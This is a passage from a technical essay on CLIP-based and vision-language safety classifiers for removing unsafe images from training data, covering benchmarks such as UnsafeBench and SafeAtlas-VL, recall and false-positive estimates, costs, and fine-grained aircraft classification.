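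The result is a soft prompt, which no longer corresponds to any sentence. Q16 now uses CLIP's ViT-L/14 by default, whose embeddings have 768 entries, so training adjusts 1,536 numbers across the two prompts. This makes Q16 effectively a linear probe that starts from a sentence and has no adjustable cutoff. It isn't zero-shot, because the labelled images determine its decision boundary.

The labelled images came from the Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID), which contains 2,941 pictures that 2,716 people rated for how morally good or bad they seemed. The written prompts did about as well as probes on ResNet50, a standard image network, which reached 78% to 82% accuracy after training on all the labelled images. The prompts recognised harmless images well but often missed negative ones. Tuning the prompts on 60 labelled images raised accuracy above 90%, and tuning them on about 1,500 raised it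 to 96.3%, with 97% recall.

These results cover only clear cases, because Schramowski and colleagues used the 962 pictures with low ratings and the 712 with high ones and left out the 1,267 in between. A laboratory filter also has to classify the images in between, such as a picture of the right equipment with nobody using it.

Q16 flagged 40,501 of ImageNet's 1.33 million images, about 3%. Gas masks were the largest group, ahead of guillotines and revolvers, with 797 images flagged, or roughly 60% of a class of about 1,300. Q16 also found disturbing images that an earlier manual survey had missed. Schramowski and colleagues advise having people review the flagged images instead of deleting them automatically.

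### Building UnsafeBench

Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *UnsafeBench* to compare such filters. They took 11 categories of unsafe image from OpenAI's content policy for its image generator DALL·E, turned the definitions into search phrases, and had a language model suggest ten more examples per category, which gave 158 queries. They ran these on LAION-5B for web images and on Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated pictures, and kept the best matches. Removing duplicates left 12,932 images.

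Two of the team labelled every image as safe, unsafe or not applicable, and a third settled disagreements. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.47. This statistic measures how far agreement exceeds chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If the final mix of labels gives a fair estimate of chance agreement, *P*ₑ is about 0.37, and two annotators gave an image the same label only about two thirds of the time. Small differences between classifiers therefore mean little. Removing the "not applicable" images left 10,146.

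Five of the eight classifiers were conventional: the Stable Diffusion filter, Q16, LAION's trained detector, MultiHeaded (five small classifiers trained on CLIP embeddings of 800 AI-generated images) and NudeNet, a nudity detector that doesn't use CLIP. The other three were vision-language models: OpenAI's GPT-4V and the smaller open models LLaVA and InstructBLIP. Qu and colleagues asked each vision-language model three times, with different wording, whether an image was safe and took the majority answer.

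### How many text matches were real targets

Qu and colleagues' image collection also shows how often text search returns the intended images. Their queries to LAION-5B returned 5,815 images, and annotators judged 1,832 of them (31.5%) unsafe, or 36% without the "not applicable" images. The share varied widely by subject: 69% for sexual content, 56% for illegal activity, 21% for health and 14% for self-harm.

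This is far better than the 5% precision of LAION's keyword tags, but LAION tagged a whole dataset. These searches kept only the top-ranked images, about 37 per query on average, and precision usually falls further down the ranking.

The figure doesn't measure recall, because nobody counted the unsafe images that the searches did not return. The same gap affects the rest of the benchmark, since an unsafe picture that matches its description poorly would probably never have entered the test set. Any recall measured there covers only pictures that a text search can find, which probably overstates how well CLIP-based filters perform.

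### Scores by category

Qu and colleagues report F1, a single number that combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is hard to interpret without a baseline, because it depends on how many of the test images are unsafe. A filter that flagged every image would have 100% recall, and its precision would equal the share of unsafe images. The table shows this baseline, calculated from the image counts, next to the reported scores for web images.

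| Category | Share unsafe | Flag everything | Q16 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 22% | 0.354 | 0.641 | 0.227 | 0.351 | 0.556 |
| Harassment | 24% | 0.392 | 0.517 | 0.167 | 0.394 | 0.706 |
| Violence | 39% | 0.565 | 0.693 | 0.413 | 0.606 | 0.774 |
| Self-harm | 14% | 0.245 | 0.421 | 0.451 | 0.275 | 0.557 |
| Sexual | 69% | 0.817 | – | 0.674 | 0.796 | 0.866 |
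| Shocking | 27% | 0.421 | 0.630 | 0.714 | 0.467 | 0.724 |
| Illegal activity | 56% | 0.718 | 0.681 | 0.498 | 0.722 | 0.897 |
| Deception | 50% | 0.667 | 0.762 | 0.376 | 0.653 | 0.827 |
| Political | 41% | 0.586 | 0.271 | 0.116 | 0.444 | 0.605 |
| Health | 21% | 0.352 | 0.144 | 0.333 | 0.379 | 0.405 |
| Spam | 45% | 0.621 | – | 0.059 | 0.380 | 0.718 |

The four other conventional classifiers cover few of these categories, but all four cover sexual content. On that category, the Stable Diffusion filter scored 0.833, LAION's detector 0.783, MultiHeaded 0.692 and NudeNet 0.650. Only the Stable Diffusion filter beat the baseline of flagging every image, which scored 0.817.

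The Stable Diffusion result is still the best evidence in favour of written concepts. An F1 of 0.833 requires a recall of at least 71%, the value if the filter made no false positives. LAION's keywords found about a third of explicit pictures. Separate cutoffs may account for much of the difference, although the test images had already matched a text search.

Illegal activity and health are the categories closest to technical content, though neither is very close. Illegal activity covers drug use, theft and vandalism, with examples such as arson, counterfeiting and credit card fraud. Health covers the treatment, prevention, diagnosis and transmission of disease, so an ordinary picture of a vaccination can count as unsafe. Q16 is the only conventional classifier that covers either category, and on web images it did worse in both than a filter that flags every image. Its health score means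 it found at most 36% of the 86 unsafe images, even if it also flagged every safe one. This is probably because its soft prompt was tuned on SMID pictures that people had rated for moral badness, and vaccination isn't immoral.

GPT-4V did well on illegal activity but only slightly better than the baseline on health. Results were weaker on AI-generated pictures. For illegal activity in these pictures, Q16 scored 0.497, LLaVA 0.534, InstructBLIP 0.665 and GPT-4V 0.701, against a baseline of 0.664. For health, Q16 scored 0.615, LLaVA 0.665, InstructBLIP 0.663 and GPT-4V 0.621, all below the baseline of 0.691. The health category itself may be part of the problem, because it's hard to say why one picture of a clinic is unsafe and another isn't.

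Giving the model a written definition helps. GPT-4V's overall F1 was 0.61 when the prompt asked only whether the image was safe, and 0.68 and 0.71 with the two prompts that included the category's definition.

F1 can also hide how many hateful images a filter misses. On hateful images from both sources, Q16 had a higher F1 than GPT-4V, 0.533 to 0.423, but it missed 31% of the hateful images while GPT-4V missed only 14%. GPT-4V scored lower because it wrongly flagged 42.5% of the safe images, compared with 16.6% for Q16. Someone removing dangerous pictures from a huge collection might well prefer GPT-4V's errors. Both false-positive rates are many times the 2.1% found in LAION's hand check, probably because these safe images had all matched a query for hateful content.

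### Training on the same images

Qu and colleagues then trained classifiers on 80% of the images and tested them on the rest. Soft prompts scored 0.687. Unlike in Q16, the trainable numbers went into the text encoder in place of words. A small network trained on the same CLIP model's image embeddings scored 0.859, about the same as a fine-tuned LLaVA (0.844) and well above GPT-4V (0.717), which had no training on these images. CLIP's embeddings evidently contained distinctions that the soft prompts did not capture.

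The small network's advantage may not carry over to other collections, because its test images came from the same 158 searches as its training images. On 594 self-harm pictures from elsewhere, it scored 0.801 and the soft prompts scored 0.971. That set seems to contain no safe images. If so, the scores correspond to a recall of about 67% and 94%, but a classifier that flagged everything would score 1, so the soft prompts may have scored higher simply because they flag more images.

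### Newer classifiers and what they cost

Later comparisons mostly favour vision-language models and newer commercial systems. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three classifiers with human labels on 400 AI-generated images. The Stable Diffusion filter agreed with the labels 59.0% of the time, MultiHeaded 73.5% and OpenAI's moderation service 89.2%. The Stable Diffusion filter scored low partly because it mainly detects sexual content, while the labels covered unsafe images in general. In *SafeVision*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue that older image classifiers are limited to particular subjects and perform poorly on new categories. Their fine-tuned vision-language model takes a written policy in its prompt. It was 92.0% and 91.3% accurate on two of their own test sets, well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o on both.

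Researchers have begun to replace the older filters for the same reason. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the open model Qwen3-VL-8B because Q16 and NudeNet can't be given new categories such as propaganda. But *ShieldCLIP* (2026) still uses Q16 and NudeNet to label its images. Rescoring its results with LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained to apply a written safety policy, gave nearly the same trends. The older filters may be good enough for ranking image generators, where many individual errors average out, but each error matters more when the goal is to remove particular images.

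Cost is much less of an obstacle to using a vision-language model than it was in 2024, when GPT-4V cost about $20 per 1,000 images, or $20 million for a billion. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran LlavaGuard on 7.94 million images in about 370 GPU-hours. At the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, a billion images would cost around $93,000, compared with $1,800 to embed them with CLIP. CLIP is still about 50 times cheaper, and a pipeline can use it to choose which images the slower model checks, but a well-funded developer could afford to skip CLIP.

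Automated filtering has grown faster than careful human checking of its results. Kanjula, Guthikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets*, ran LlavaGuard on the 558,000 images used to pretrain LLaVA. It flagged 7,600, and a language model that read LlavaGuard's explanations confirmed 7,111 of them. Kanjula and colleagues left checking the accuracy to future work, so the precision and recall are unknown.

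### Similar rates, different images

Friedrich and colleagues also ran four safety models on the same 1.5 million web photographs. Only the Stable Diffusion filter was of the older CLIP type.

| Safety model | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 0.94% |
| ShieldGemma 2 (Google) | 1.07% |
| Stable Diffusion filter | 1.18% |
| LlamaGuard 3 (Meta) | 3.38% |

The models flagged mostly different photographs, even though the first three rates are close. The four rates add up to 6.57%, and at least one model flagged 6.1% of the photographs. If the models had mostly flagged the same ones, the 6.1% would be much nearer to 3.38%, the highest of the four rates. Because 6.1% is so close to 6.57%, at least nine in ten of the flagged photographs were flagged by only one model. Even if every overlap were between LlavaGuard and the Stable Diffusion filter, they would share only about half of LlavaGuard's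 flags.

Some disagreement is expected because the models apply different policies. The photographs had no human labels, so we can't tell which model was right. A plausible flagging rate is not evidence that a filter has found the right images, and using a second model to estimate the recall of the first could be badly misleading.

### The effect of unsafe images left in the data

The main experiment in *No Safe Dose* tested whether removing unsafe images changes what a model can do. Friedrich and colleagues trained the same image generator on datasets with different shares of unsafe images, as labelled by LlavaGuard. They gave each version 10,000 prompts, including 9,000 meant to elicit unsafe images.

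| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe share of generated images |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

About 1% of the images generated from the 1,000 harmless prompts were unsafe, regardless of the training data. The proportion of unsafe images in the training data mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe output in a dataset of 8 million and 26.2% in a dataset of 1 million. Filtering did not measurably reduce image quality.

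Filtering everything that LlavaGuard flagged still left the rate of unsafe outputs at 16.6%. A stricter filter, which dropped any image that one of the four models had flagged, lowered it only to 13.6%. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the generator can assemble unsafe pictures from parts it learned in safe ones. A model might similarly piece together a laboratory procedure from harmless pictures of each step. The benefit of filtering was also fragile. Further training on about 3,000 attractive and entirely safe images raised the rate from 16.6% to 25.3%.

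One of the additional runs helps estimate what a filter with poor recall would achieve. In a smaller test of 4,000 prompts, the unsafe rate was 20.0% when 1.2% of the training images were unsafe, 18.4% when 0.6% were, and 15.6% when none were. Removing half of the unsafe images therefore gave a little over a third of the benefit of removing them all. The sampling error is large (about 0.6 points on each rate), but the result suggests that removing the last unsafe images matters at least as much as removing the first, and the last are likely to be the ones a prompt misses.

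The effect was strongest for nudity and sexual content and weak or absent for hate and self-harm. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that nudity and sexual content depend on knowing what something looks like, while hate and self-harm depend on interpreting a scene. Pictures of a laboratory technique probably belong with the first group, which would make filtering them more worthwhile. But the smallest nonzero share in the experiment, 0.6%, is 600 times the 1 in 100,000 assumed earlier for a laboratory procedure. The experiment also tested generating pictures, not explaining how to do something.

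## SafeAtlas-VL: 8,480 descriptions matched against 200 million photographs

Stable Diffusion's filter compares each image with about 20 concepts, and Q16 compares it with two soft prompts. Using far more descriptions could reduce missed targets, because an image that matches one description poorly may still match another. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) used more than 8,480 descriptions, though to collect training images for guard models rather than to clean a dataset. Guard models judge whether an image, or a conversation about it, is safe.

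### From 55 subcategories to 8,480 texts

SafeAtlas-VL started with 211.4 million images from news sites, social media, search engines and Common Crawl, plus 26.8 million AI-generated ones. Filters removed images flagged as showing minors, identifiable faces or watermarks, then those that were blurred, very dark or very bright. CLIP was also used to remove near-duplicates. When two images had a cosine similarity above 0.95, only the better one was kept.

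SafeAtlas-VL's list of harms builds on *SPA-VL* (2024), a safety dataset whose images came from searching LAION-5B using only the names of its classes. Wang and colleagues expanded the names by having the language models GPT-4o and Qwen3.5 write ten keyword phrases and more than 150 short scene descriptions, such as "An image of shoplifting in stores", for each of 55 subcategories, grouped into 15 categories. That should come to at least 8,800 texts. Reviewers removed ambiguous or irrelevant ones, which probably explains the lower total of 8,480.

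If *T*ᵤ is the set of texts for subcategory *u*, the score of image *x* for that subcategory is its best match:

$$\text{rel}(x,u) = \max_{t \in T_u} \cos(x,t)$$

The pipeline keeps an image if its highest score across all 55 subcategories exceeds 0.3, and assigns it to the subcategory with that score. The number of descriptions hardly affects the total compute. Comparing every image in the pool with every description takes about 2 trillion dot products, which a single data-centre GPU can compute in minutes once the images are embedded.

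Like Stable Diffusion's filter, the list has no contrast prompts to lower the score of a lookalike. Wang and colleagues don't say which CLIP model they used or why they chose a cutoff of 0.3. That cutoff is much stricter with some CLIP models than with others.

### How many images were left

Two vision-language models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o, then labelled images independently, and the pipeline discarded any image they disagreed on. The published counts cover only the start and end of the process.

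| Stage | Images |
|---|---|
| Original pool | 238.2 million |
| After quality checks and removal of duplicates | Not reported |
| After the 0.3 cutoff | Not reported |
| After labelling by the two models | Not reported |
| Final training set | 746,895 |
| Final images with a safety label of their own | 228,727 |
| Of these, labelled clearly safe | 155,474 |

The final set is 0.31% of the pool, but this isn't the share that passed the CLIP cutoff, because Wang and colleagues sampled from the labelled images at the end.

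About 68% of the labelled images were clearly safe. Because the sampling selected images partly by their safety label, the precision of the CLIP step could be well above or below 32%, and that figure can't be compared with the 31.5% that Qu and colleagues found when they searched LAION-5B. Some of the safe images also matched their text correctly, since the texts include descriptions of legal activities, such as "A photo containing a trade negotiation scene".

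Some of the AI-generated images were made from the same scene descriptions that CLIP later matched them against. These images should score unusually well against those descriptions, so generated images may be overrepresented in the final set. The counts don't separate them from photographs.

### Weapons, drugs and dangerous substances

Five subcategories come closest to hazardous technical content. Wang and colleagues don't give the number of images in each, but they count the questions that language models wrote about them. Each image has at most four questions, so dividing the question count by four gives the minimum number of images.

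| Subcategory | Questions not labelled clearly safe | Minimum number of images |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-Pharmaceuticals | 14,234 | 3,559 |
| Weapon | 10,149 | 2,538 |
| Biological and Chemical Harms | 9,636 | 2,409 |
| Drug-Related Crimes | 3,565 | 892 |
| Illegal Drugs | 297 | 75 |

The low count for Illegal Drugs may not mean that such pictures are rare. The subcategory's texts cover misinformation about drugs as well as the drugs themselves, and it shares the phrase "drug trafficking" with Drug-Related Crimes. An image that matches this phrase best has the same score in both subcategories, so its assignment is arbitrary, though a removal filter would drop it either way.

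A more serious problem for laboratory images is that the printed samples for Biological and Chemical Harms mostly name a kind of danger, without describing equipment or what a person's hands are doing. They would probably match hazard signs and people in protective suits better than a plain photograph of someone at a bench. The full list may be more specific, since the paper prints only four phrases and four scenes per subcategory. For plate streaking, a designer would want a text for each visible stage, such as a wire loop touching the jelly or a finished plate with zigzag lines of colonies. The discussion of aircraft models below covers whether such detail helps CLIP tell similar classes apart.

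### The cost of 8,480 chances

With a fixed cutoff, each added text can raise recall, but false positives add up, as they do across the concepts in Stable Diffusion's filter. If each of *n* texts wrongly passes a harmless image with probability *p*, and the texts err independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

$$F = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each text wrongly matches 1 in 100,000 harmless images, which would be an excellent rate for a single prompt, *F* is about 8.1% with 8,480 texts. In a pool of 238 million images, that would produce about 19 million false positives.

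Real texts are correlated, which lowers the figure. A picture that matches one description of a casino will probably match several others. If all the texts within a subcategory always passed or failed together, there would be only 55 independent chances, and *F* would be about 0.055%. The true rate for a list like this one presumably lies between these two figures, which differ by a factor of almost 150, so a designer would have to measure it.

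Raising the cutoff lowers the rate but also reduces recall. To hold *F* to 0.1% with 8,480 independent texts, each could wrongly match only about 1 harmless image in 8.5 million. If the cosines of harmless images follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.03, a plausible assumption for CLIP, the cutoff would have to rise by just under 0.03. With ViT-B/32, a similar increase, from 0.300 to 0.325, halves the share of web images that pass even against their own captions.

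Looking first for the descriptions that match the most harmless images is probably better. A single vague description that matches 1% of harmless images adds as many false positives as 1,000 descriptions that each match 1 in 100,000. A designer could compare every description with a random sample of web images, count the matches for each, and rewrite the broadest descriptions or raise their cutoffs. Wang and colleagues had people read the descriptions, but they don't report these counts. Outsiders can't easily produce them, because the dataset card for *SafeAtlas-VL* doesn't list the matched description or its cosine similarity among the public fields.

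### An audit of the images that were kept

Human reviewers checked 100 images from each of the 15 categories, along with one question and one answer about each image. They judged 94.3% of these 4,500 items correct. This figure combines images, questions and answers, so it doesn't show how many of the images were correct. If all of the about 257 errors were in images, 17% of the 1,500 images would have been wrong. The texts were revised using the reviewers' findings before the final run, so the finished dataset may be somewhat better than the sample.

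The audit didn't cover images that CLIP had rejected, and Wang and colleagues give no recall for the CLIP step, so readers can't tell what share of the pool's weapon images the 8,480 descriptions found.

Estimating recall would require searching a random sample of the whole pool for targets, which is hard when they are rare. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a million images contain about ten. A vision-language model makes the search more practical. At the price estimated earlier for LlavaGuard, about $93 per million images, screening 40 million images to find around 400 targets would cost roughly $3,700. An expert would still have to check the images the model selected, and any target that both CLIP and the larger model missed would go undetected. Even so, the cost is low enough that a team relying on a CLIP filter has little reason not to try this.

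### What a second model can recover

A slower model placed after CLIP receives only the images that CLIP passes, so the pipeline's recall is the share of target images that CLIP passes multiplied by the share of those that the second model confirms. If CLIP passes 70% of the target images and the second model confirms 95% of those, the pipeline finds 66.5% of the targets, and a perfect second model would raise this only to 70%.

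Vendrow, Pantazis and colleagues (2024), in *INQUIRE*, measured this limit on 5 million wildlife photographs, using 250 searches like those ecologists make. Their main score, mean average precision over the top 50 results, is higher when relevant pictures appear nearer the top, up to a maximum of 100. They ranked the photographs with a large CLIP model, ViT-H/14, then had GPT-4o reorder the top results.

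| Method | Top 50 reordered | Top 100 reordered |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| CLIP, then GPT-4o | 39.6 | 43.7 |
| CLIP, then a perfect second model | 50.3 | 65.6 |

GPT-4o got about a third of the possible gain with the longer list. A current model would probably get closer to 65.6, but couldn't exceed that score unless it were given more of CLIP's results. The choice of CLIP model also made a large difference. OpenAI's original ViT-L/14 scored 14.4 on its own and ViT-B/32 only 7.5, so a pipeline built on either would have started from a much lower score.

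These scores may overstate CLIP's performance. Where species labels couldn't narrow the search, annotators looked only at the top results from the same ViT-H/14 model, continuing until at least 100 in a row were irrelevant. They would have missed relevant pictures that the model ranked very low. *VisRet* (2025) found a more severe version of this problem on two especially hard test sets, where reordering CLIP's top 30 results left the scores at or near zero.

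### Labelled images first, then four judges

To collect images for SafeVision, Xu and colleagues first ran a trained classifier over LAION-400M. They had built it by fine-tuning SigLIP on unsafe images gathered by hand in ten predefined categories. They then gave four vision-language models the definition of the category that the classifier had chosen for an image, and kept the image only if all four classified it as belonging to that category.

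Requiring all four models to agree gives clean labels but loses some true targets. If each model recognised 90% of true targets and their errors were independent, only 66% would be kept. The loss would be smaller if the models tended to miss the same images.

The answers also depend on how the question is worded. An image of weapons or substance abuse could enter the dataset only if InternVL2.5-26B, one of the four judges, returned a yes for it. When Xu and colleagues later had the same model choose among all the categories for images from that class, it identified only 34% of them.

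The training set has 524,875 images, of which 324,322 are sexual, 28,162 show weapons or substance abuse, and only 250 show self-harm. We can't tell from these counts whether self-harm pictures are that rare in LAION-400M or whether the pipeline missed most of them, so recall still needs to be measured even with fine-tuning.

### Collecting examples and removing them

Both pipelines were built to collect images, and for that purpose a missed image costs little. If a pool contains a million pictures of weapons and CLIP finds a tenth of them, 100,000 are left to train on. When Wang and colleagues trained their guard models on different fractions of the data, performance kept rising, but the curve flattened between half the dataset and all of it. Losing half the examples at random would have done only modest damage. (Losing one whole kind of picture could be much worse, since the guard would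 never learn to recognise it.)

For a removal filter, the same 10% recall leaves 900,000 pictures of weapons in the training data. Experiments by Friedrich and colleagues suggest that removing only some unsafe images brings a less than proportional benefit.

A designer who wanted to turn such a pipeline into a removal filter would have to reverse several of its choices, most clearly how it handles disagreement between models. Suppose two models each recognise 90% of targets and wrongly flag 5% of harmless images, with independent errors. Keeping only the images that both flag, as a collector would, finds 81% of the targets with a false-positive rate of 0.25%. Removing every image that either one flags catches 99% of the targets but raises the false-positive rate to 9.75%. Both approaches discard disputed images, but the collector does so because their labels are unreliable, while the filter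 does so because they might be targets.

The CLIP cutoff should be lower as well, since the second model can identify the extra false positives. A strict cutoff made more sense when the second stage was expensive. At LlavaGuard's estimated price, sending the highest-scoring 10% of a billion images to a vision-language model would cost about $9,300.

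## Aircraft models and other categories that look alike

More specific descriptions help only if CLIP can detect the differences they describe. A picture of a hand streaking a plate looks almost the same as one of a hand holding up a finished plate. Classes that differ only in small visual details are called fine-grained categories, and researchers often test models on them with FGVC-Aircraft, a set of photographs of 100 aircraft variants. Some of these are versions of the same airliner, such as the Boeing 737-700 and 737-800. The 737-800 is essentially a longer 737-700, and one way to tell them apart is to count the exits over the wing.

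### The original scores and the best current ones

Radford and colleagues tested the 2021 ViT-L/14 on several fine-grained datasets using only the class names. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) retested the same model in *CLIP-FMoE*. The last two columns show Bolya and colleagues' results for the largest SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder models.

| Test | Classes | CLIP, 2021 | CLIP, 2026 re-run | SigLIP 2 | Perception Encoder |
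|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 37 | 93.5% | 93.2% | 97.8% | 96.9% |
| Flowers | 102 | 78.7% | 79.2% | 91.5% | 91.4% |
| Cars | 196 | 77.3% | 77.9% | 95.9% | 94.7% |
| Aircraft | 100 | 36.1% | 31.8% | 73.6% | 78.2% |

The two CLIP columns differ noticeably only on aircraft, probably because the prompts were worded differently. Relative to chance, the original model did even worse at judging whether a slide of lymph node tissue contains a tumour. ViT-L/14 was right 58.8% of the time and the smaller ViT-B/16 48.1%, compared with 50% for guessing.

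A filter could flag every aircraft picture for which the target variant ranks first among 100 variants. With ViT-B/32, the average recall per variant is 20.0%, according to *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026), so such a filter would on average miss four in five pictures of its target variant. If all variants were equally common, its precision among aircraft pictures would also be about 20%.

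CLIP often ranks the right variant near the top but not first, and it is in the model's top five 49.0% of the time. Flagging every picture with the target in the top five would raise recall to 49%, but it would also flag five times as many pictures and reduce precision to about 10%.

### Why cars are easier than aircraft

*No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) calls the car and aircraft tests challenging because each covers sub-classes of a single kind of object. That can't be the whole explanation, since the SigLIP model in its comparison scored 90.9% on cars and 43.8% on aircraft.

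Captions probably account for much of the difference. Many car pictures come from sale listings, which give the make, model and year, and pet owners often mention the breed. A traveller's photograph of an airliner is more likely to have a caption about the airline or the destination than about the model.

An experiment by Radford and colleagues supports this. They trained the same small CLIP model on two collections of equal size, one of Flickr photographs and one drawn from CLIP's usual training data. On flowers, the Flickr version scored 48.6% with prompts and the other 21.7%, while linear probes on the two models scored 94.4% and 89.8%. Both image encoders had learned to tell flowers apart, but the Flickr version had learned far more of their names. On cars, the Flickr version scored 3.8% with prompts and the other 10.9%. Radford and colleagues suspect that the results reflect how many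 relevant pictures each collection contained. Linear probes on cars scored 31.4% for the Flickr version and 50.3% for the other, so the training data affects what the image encoder learns as well as which names it can match.

Longer captions don't necessarily help. Tran and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-L/14 on about 3 million pictures with detailed machine-written captions. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on a scene test from 67.6% to 71.2% but lowered it on aircraft from 31.8% to 25.8%. Their method, which tries to preserve the model's existing abilities, still lowered aircraft accuracy by about two points. A caption such as "a white passenger jet on a runway at dusk" may describe the scene well without naming the aircraft variant. *GoldiCLIP* (2026) suggests that its weak fine-grained results have a similar cause, along with its small training set of 30 million images. A SigLIP model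 trained on that amount of data scored 5.7% on aircraft.

Machine-written captions aren't the only possible cause. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* found that fine-tuning ViT-B/32 on 12 million pictures with ordinary web captions also lowered its aircraft score, from 20.0% to 17.5%, even as its ImageNet score rose slightly. A designer who fine-tunes CLIP for general accuracy could make it worse at the distinction the filter needs without noticing.

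More training data of the same kind may improve accuracy only slightly. *microCLIP* (2025) compares two versions of the first MetaCLIP, trained on 400 million and 2.5 billion pairs. The larger set raised aircraft accuracy from 28.2% to only 29.8%.

### Small details and image resolution

Some details are too small to remain visible after an image is resized. Most CLIP models take images 224 pixels wide. If a 737-800, which is 39.5 metres long, fills that width, each metre takes up less than 6 pixels and neighbouring windows are about 3 pixels apart. At 448 pixels, the windows are about 6 pixels apart.

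The problem can be worse in laboratory photographs. In a picture showing a metre of bench, a wire loop 4 millimetres wide would be less than one pixel wide if the image were 224 pixels across, and less than two at 448. No prompt about the loop could help with such a picture, although a close-up of the hand holding it would show the loop clearly enough.

Bolya and colleagues compare models that differ in resolution, size and training data, so the separate effects of these factors are hard to measure. The table also includes the original CLIP models for reference. DFN is a CLIP model from Apple trained on image-text pairs selected by another network.

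| Model | Image encoder parameters | Image width in pixels | Aircraft accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.1 billion | 224 | 27.1% |
| SigLIP B/16 | 0.1 billion | 224 | 44.0% |
| SigLIP 2 B/16 | 0.1 billion | 224 | 54.8% |
| Perception Encoder B | 0.1 billion | 224 | 57.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.3 billion | 224 | 36.1% |
| SigLIP 2 L/16 | 0.3 billion | 384 | 67.0% |
| Perception Encoder L | 0.3 billion | 336 | 67.8% |
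| EVA-CLIP 18B | 17.5 billion | 224 | 59.7% |
| DFN-H+ | 0.6 billion | 378 | 72.5% |
| SigLIP 2 g-opt | 1.1 billion | 384 | 73.6% |
| Perception Encoder G | 1.9 billion | 448 | 78.2% |

The four smallest models take images of the same width and have about the same number of parameters, but the last was more than twice as accurate as the first, so better training must explain the gain. Model size alone seems to matter less. EVA-CLIP has about 29 times as many parameters as DFN-H+ but scored almost 13 points lower, possibly because it takes 224-pixel images or was trained on less data.

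### How much of the weakness remains

Perception Encoder's largest model has an error rate of 21.8% on aircraft, about a third of the original ViT-L/14's 63.9%. At 78.2% accuracy, it has also caught up with the generative models of 2025. *Zero-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports 77.1% accuracy on aircraft using OpenAI's GPT-4o or o4-mini, more than twice the 32.7% of LaBo, a method based on CLIP. The paper also cites CascadeVLM, which combines CLIP with a generative model and scored 85.6% on cars but only 36.8% on aircraft.

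CLIP's aircraft score in 2021 is therefore not a good reason to reject prompt filtering today, but progress on a famous test may not carry over to less familiar categories. On iNaturalist 2017, which covers more than 5,000 species of plants and animals, the largest Perception Encoder scored 41.1% and the largest SigLIP 2 scored 31.5%. Part of the difference from their aircraft scores comes from having many more classes to choose from. Still, a laboratory technique that few captions name probably has more in common with an obscure species than with a well-known aircraft model.

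### Whether the embedding contains the detail

Comparing a prompt with a linear probe on the same embeddings helps to find the cause of a low score. If only the prompt does badly, the embedding contains the relevant detail but the prompt doesn't pick it out. If the probe also does badly, even with plenty of labelled images, the embedding either lacks the detail or encodes it in a way that a linear boundary can't separate.

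*Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees* (Xue, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports results for prompts and for probes trained on 16 labelled images per class, both with CLIP's ResNet-50. *UniFGVC* (2025) adds results for GDA, which combines the prompt with a simple statistical model of the labelled embeddings.

| Test | Prompt | Probe, 16 images per class | GDA, 16 images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
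| Flowers | 66.1% | 95.0% | 96.0% |
| Satellite images of land use | 37.6% | 82.8% | 87.2% |
| Textures | 42.3% | 64.0% | 67.0% |
| Cars | 55.6% | 70.1% | 75.2% |
| Aircraft | 17.3% | 36.4% | 41.8% |
| Pet breeds | 85.8% | 76.4% | 88.8% |

For flowers and satellite images, the embedding clearly contains information that the prompt doesn't capture. The flower probe cut the error rate from 34% to 5% without changing the image encoder. Radford and colleagues found that even one labelled picture per class did better than the prompt on both tests.

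On pet breeds, the prompt scored 9 points higher than a probe trained on 16 images per breed. So few images fit many possible boundaries between breeds, and the breed's name narrows the options. When the probe was trained on all the training images in Radford and colleagues' tests, it scored within about 3 points of the prompt, and both were above 90%. A probe trained on 16 images per breed can therefore underestimate how much information the embedding contains.

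That matters for aircraft, where the probe was twice as accurate as the prompt but still wrong almost two thirds of the time. GDA scored 17.6% with one labelled image per variant, 28.3% with four and 41.8% with sixteen. Its accuracy was still rising, so some of the missing detail may be in the embedding after all. A designer who trains a probe on a few dozen laboratory pictures and gets a poor result should plot accuracy against the number of pictures before concluding that CLIP's embedding doesn't capture the difference.

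Soft prompts need enough examples too. *UniFGVC* reports that CoOp, an early method for learning them, scored 9.6% on aircraft with one labelled image per variant, well below the written prompt's 17.3%. A single photograph can't show whether the label refers to the aircraft, the airline's colours or the runway.

The designer of a laboratory filter can compare a text prompt with a trained probe on pictures of a harmless technique and its closest look-alikes. If neither can tell them apart and more training pictures don't help the probe, the filter needs a different encoder or higher resolution.

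### Would better prompts fix it?

Aircraft names may just be poor prompts. Many people who couldn't picture a "737-800" could still look for two exits over the wing. Several methods use a language model to describe what each class looks like, then use the descriptions as extra prompts. CuPL, one of the best known, averages an image's similarity to all the descriptions of a class.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Heuristic Prompting*, went further and asked for features that separate a class from its look-alikes. Their program finds the ten class names whose text embeddings lie closest to the target's, then asks GPT-4.1 what distinguishes the target from those ten. For a hammerhead shark, "T-shaped flattened head" is useful and "smooth gray body" isn't. The program joins three such features with "or" in each prompt and selects up to 50 prompts that overlap as little as possible.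 The final score for a class is a weighted average,

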